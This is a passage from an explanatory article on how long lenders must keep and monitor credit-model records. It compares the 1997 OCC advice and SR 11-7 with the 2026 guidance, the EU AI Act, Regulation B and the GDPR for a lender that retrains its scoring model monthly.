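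The OCC also wanted banks to test an adjusted model and the original side by side against real outcomes before switching. A lender that retrains monthly can do this only on older loans whose outcomes are already known, because a new version has no outcomes of its own when it goes live.

The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) gave banks even more specific advice. It warned that accepted applicants' creditworthiness normally takes up to 18 to 24 months to become apparent. The OCC therefore divided monitoring into front-end and back-end reports. A bank can produce front-end reports, such as a comparison of actual and expected scores, almost immediately, but must wait until accounts have aged to produce back-end reports on late payments by vintage. The OCC also recommended logging every event that might affect lending, so that a later reader could tell a change of strategy from a failing model,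 but many banks had no such log.

The OCC's 1997 bulletin distinguished ranking from calibration. In its example, the ratio of good accounts to bad ones among borrowers with a score of 200 falls from 60:1 to 30:1, while the scores still rank borrowers correctly. Developers often called such a model valid, but the OCC noted that the loans it approved might be performing worse.

### What the 2026 guidance leaves out

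On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation published new guidance, which the Federal Reserve issued as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. It replaced SR 11-7. On the same day, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the 1997 bulletin on credit scoring.

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
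| Long forecast horizons | Back-testing, plus shorter-period checks and early-warning metrics | Nothing specific |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | Depends on the model, its use and its data |
| Adjusted models | Test old and new versions against outcomes | No side-by-side test |
| Staff overrides | Record the reasons and track the results | No mention |
| Inventory | Models in use, in development or recently retired | Models in use or in development |
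| How long to keep records | No period | No period |

The new guidance also no longer discusses early-warning metrics, override analysis or side-by-side testing in detail, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

Banks should still compare a model's output with real outcomes, but how they do so now depends on the model's objectives and the available data. The Federal Reserve also lets the frequency of monitoring reports depend on whether new data is available. The 2011 text had a similar line, but under its passage on long horizons, a bank could not assume it had nothing to report in a year without outcomes. The closest passage in the new text covers banks that urgently need a model before they have finished validating it. They should consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely, which is sensible advice for a model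 whose first loans haven't matured.

The change to the inventory affects any lender that retrains its model monthly. The January 2026 version is neither in use nor in development once the February version replaces it, so a bank that followed the new wording closely could drop it from the inventory before anyone had evaluated its performance.

SR 11-7 was never law, but according to Orrick it drove substantial spending on validation and documentation. The 2026 guidance states that it sets no enforceable standards and that a bank won't face supervisory criticism for not following it. A footnote says the agencies can still act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of models.

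The agencies also expect the new guidance to be relevant mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, while Orrick puts the earlier threshold at $1 billion. The hypothetical lender has less than $400 million in loans outstanding, so it would be far below both thresholds. The guidance may still be relevant to a smaller bank that relies heavily on complex models, as a lender that automates every decision probably does.

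### The agencies' reasons and their critics

The agencies cite 15 years of supervisory experience, comments from the industry and advances in modelling. They want each bank to match its effort to the size of its risks. Orrick adds that, according to industry feedback and recent OCC comments, the old guidance had been applied more rigidly than intended, especially at community banks. That complaint is fair when it concerns annual validation of a simple model at a small bank, but it is a weaker reason for dropping the passage on long horizons, which was one paragraph long and described a problem that large lenders have too.

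Critics have focused on the new guidance's exclusion of generative and agentic AI, meaning systems that produce text or other content and systems that carry out tasks on their own. The agencies excluded these systems because they consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that this leaves bankers to sort out many of the problems themselves. The exclusion doesn't affect ordinary credit models, since the guidance still covers statistical models and other kinds of AI. For loans that take a year to mature, the loss of the early-warning passage matters more.

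FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren urged the three agencies to reverse policy changes that curb examiners' powers. Her letter was about exposure to cyberattacks, not credit models.

In June 2026, unnamed sources told CNA that US bank examiners had begun asking banks to map where they used AI in lending and other high-risk areas (*Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*). On 4 November, the OCC gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic systems. According to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, it creates no new requirements but suggests that banks keep enough records to reconstruct an AI system's significant actions.

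The examples in the OCC's AI framework put real-time credit decisions in the highest of four risk tiers, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026). Under the framework, validating a system only once may not be enough if updates change its behaviour, as Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes. A credit model retrained monthly has much the same problem, but it stays under the April guidance.

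### Logs and monitoring under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes a system as *high-risk* if it assesses the creditworthiness of individuals or sets their credit scores. Systems that detect financial fraud are excepted, so the duties below don't apply to a model that a payment company uses to block suspected fraud, even though its outcomes also arrive late. The duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring. Systems already in use by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, and it isn't obvious that retraining the same design on new data would count as such a change.

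Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people recognise risks and substantial changes to the system, and support monitoring after release. The Act lists the minimum contents of a log for remote biometric identification but not for credit, so a lender has to decide for itself whether to log the inputs, the score and the model version.

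Article 19 covers the *provider*, the company that develops the system or has it developed, and Article 26 covers the *deployer*, the company that uses it. A lender that builds its own model is both. Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

Suppose a European lender approves 2,000 loans in January 2028, and its borrowers default on the same timetable as the hypothetical lender's. After six months, 28 have defaulted. If the lender deletes its logs then, it loses the inputs for the 72 borrowers who will default later and the 1,900 who won't, before it can tell the two groups apart. It could never compare the model's predictions with the outcomes, borrower by borrower.

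The words "appropriate to the intended purpose" can be read as requiring logs to be kept for longer than six months. If a system's purpose is to predict default within 12 months and its logs have to support monitoring, a retention period that ends before the outcome is hard to call appropriate. This interpretation relies on reading the two articles together, however, and the only figure in the Act for log retention is six months.

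Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial-services law requires. The retention period depends on which law applies. Banks that use their own default estimates to calculate capital, for example, need at least five years of data for retail loans and must regularly compare estimated with actual default rates. For a lender outside these rules, only the AI Act's six-month minimum and any additional national requirements apply.

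Article 72 requires *post-market monitoring*. The provider must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. A financial institution can build this into the monitoring it already does. The article doesn't specifically address late outcomes, so a plan could rely on the stability of scores and never mention defaults. A supervisor reading such a plan should ask when the provider will first compare a prediction with a result.

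The meaning of "lifetime" is also unclear when a model is replaced every month. If each monthly version were a separate system, its lifetime would end eleven months before its loans matured. But the Act doesn't treat a change to a continuously learning system as a substantial modification if the provider planned and documented it in advance. This suggests that a planned series of versions counts as one system, so the monitoring duty would continue after any one version was retired.

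When a lender buys its scores from another company, the vendor knows how the model works but the lender holds the repayment records. Article 72 mentions data that deployers may provide, but a vendor that needs those records to check the model's calibration would be wise to secure access to them in the contract.

Providers must keep the technical documentation, which includes the monitoring plan, for ten years after the system goes into service. A reviewer in 2031 could therefore read how a lender had planned to check its January 2028 loans but find that the logs needed for the check had been deleted in July 2028.

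### Twenty-five months for American credit applications

American anti-discrimination law requires lenders to keep records. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, applies to lenders of every size, including those that are not banks. For consumer credit, a lender must keep the application, the information used to evaluate it, and the notice of its decision with any statement of reasons, for 25 months after it notifies the applicant. The usual period for business credit is 12 months. A lender that decides by computer need only keep the information it entered into the system.

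For the loan of 10 January 2026, the 25-month period runs until 10 February 2028. That is long enough to check the optimised target, whose 12-month window closes 13 months earlier, but too short to check the intended result, because the last instalment is due 11 months later. The rule also covers the 36,000 applicants whom the hypothetical lender refuses each year, so the lender can't replace their exact figures with broad bands, or destroy the keys to their encrypted inputs, until the 25 months are over.

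Keeping the records longer than Regulation B requires may be wise, because an applicant has five years to sue for discrimination. The regulation doesn't require the lender to record how a loan turned out, or to keep the model that calculated the applicant's score.

The regulation's one rule about checking is that a scoring system counts as "demonstrably and statistically sound" only if the lender periodically reviews its performance. The regulation doesn't say how often. The OCC reminded banks of this requirement in 1997. Only a system with that status may use age as a predictive factor, and even then it can't treat applicants aged 62 or over less favourably because of their age.

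### How long data protection law allows

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also limits how long European lenders may keep data that identify a person. A lender may keep such data only for as long as it needs them for its stated purpose, and when it collects them it must tell people how long it will keep them or how it will decide. A lender that wants to compare three-year losses with the original inputs therefore has to plan to keep those inputs before the first application arrives. If it promises to delete everything after a year, it will not have the data to show later that it chose the wrong target.

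In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit bureau may not keep records of people's release from their remaining debts after insolvency for longer than the public register does. The German credit bureau SCHUFA had kept them for three years, although the register deleted them after six months. The ruling doesn't settle how long a lender may keep an input as evidence of its own decision, which is a different purpose, but a lender that copies such entries into its decision records should be ready to justify keeping them.

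The GDPR allows personal data to be stored longer for statistical purposes, with safeguards. Calculating a cohort's default rate probably qualifies. Retraining a credit model is harder to justify on this basis, because the model is used to make decisions about particular people, and under the regulation's preamble statistical results should not support such decisions. Records with the names removed are still personal data, and still subject to the storage limit, if someone can reasonably link them back to a borrower, for instance through a decision identifier.

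A lender that can explain why it needs 36 months of records can justify keeping them under both laws, which limits the conflict with the AI Act. Refused applicants have no loan outcome to wait for, so the lender needs another reason to keep their records, such as possible legal claims or a planned study of whom the model rejects.

For a three-year loan with a 12-month default window, the rules compare as follows:

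| Rule | What the lender must keep | For how long | Past the 12-month outcome? | Past the end of the loan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR 11-7 (2011, withdrawn) | Model documentation and inventory (guidance only) | No period | Up to the bank | Up to the bank |
| SR 26-2 (2026) | Model documentation and inventory (guidance only) | No period | Up to the bank | Up to the bank |
| Regulation B | Application, information used, notice and reasons | 25 months after notice | Yes, by 13 months | No, 11 months short |
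| AI Act, logs | Automatic logs of the system's operation | Suited to the purpose, at least 6 months | Not at the minimum | Not at the minimum |
| AI Act, technical documentation | Design and monitoring plan, but no individual decisions | 10 years | Yes | Yes |
| GDPR | Nothing; it limits how long personal data may be kept | No longer than the purpose requires | If the purpose requires it | If the purpose requires it |
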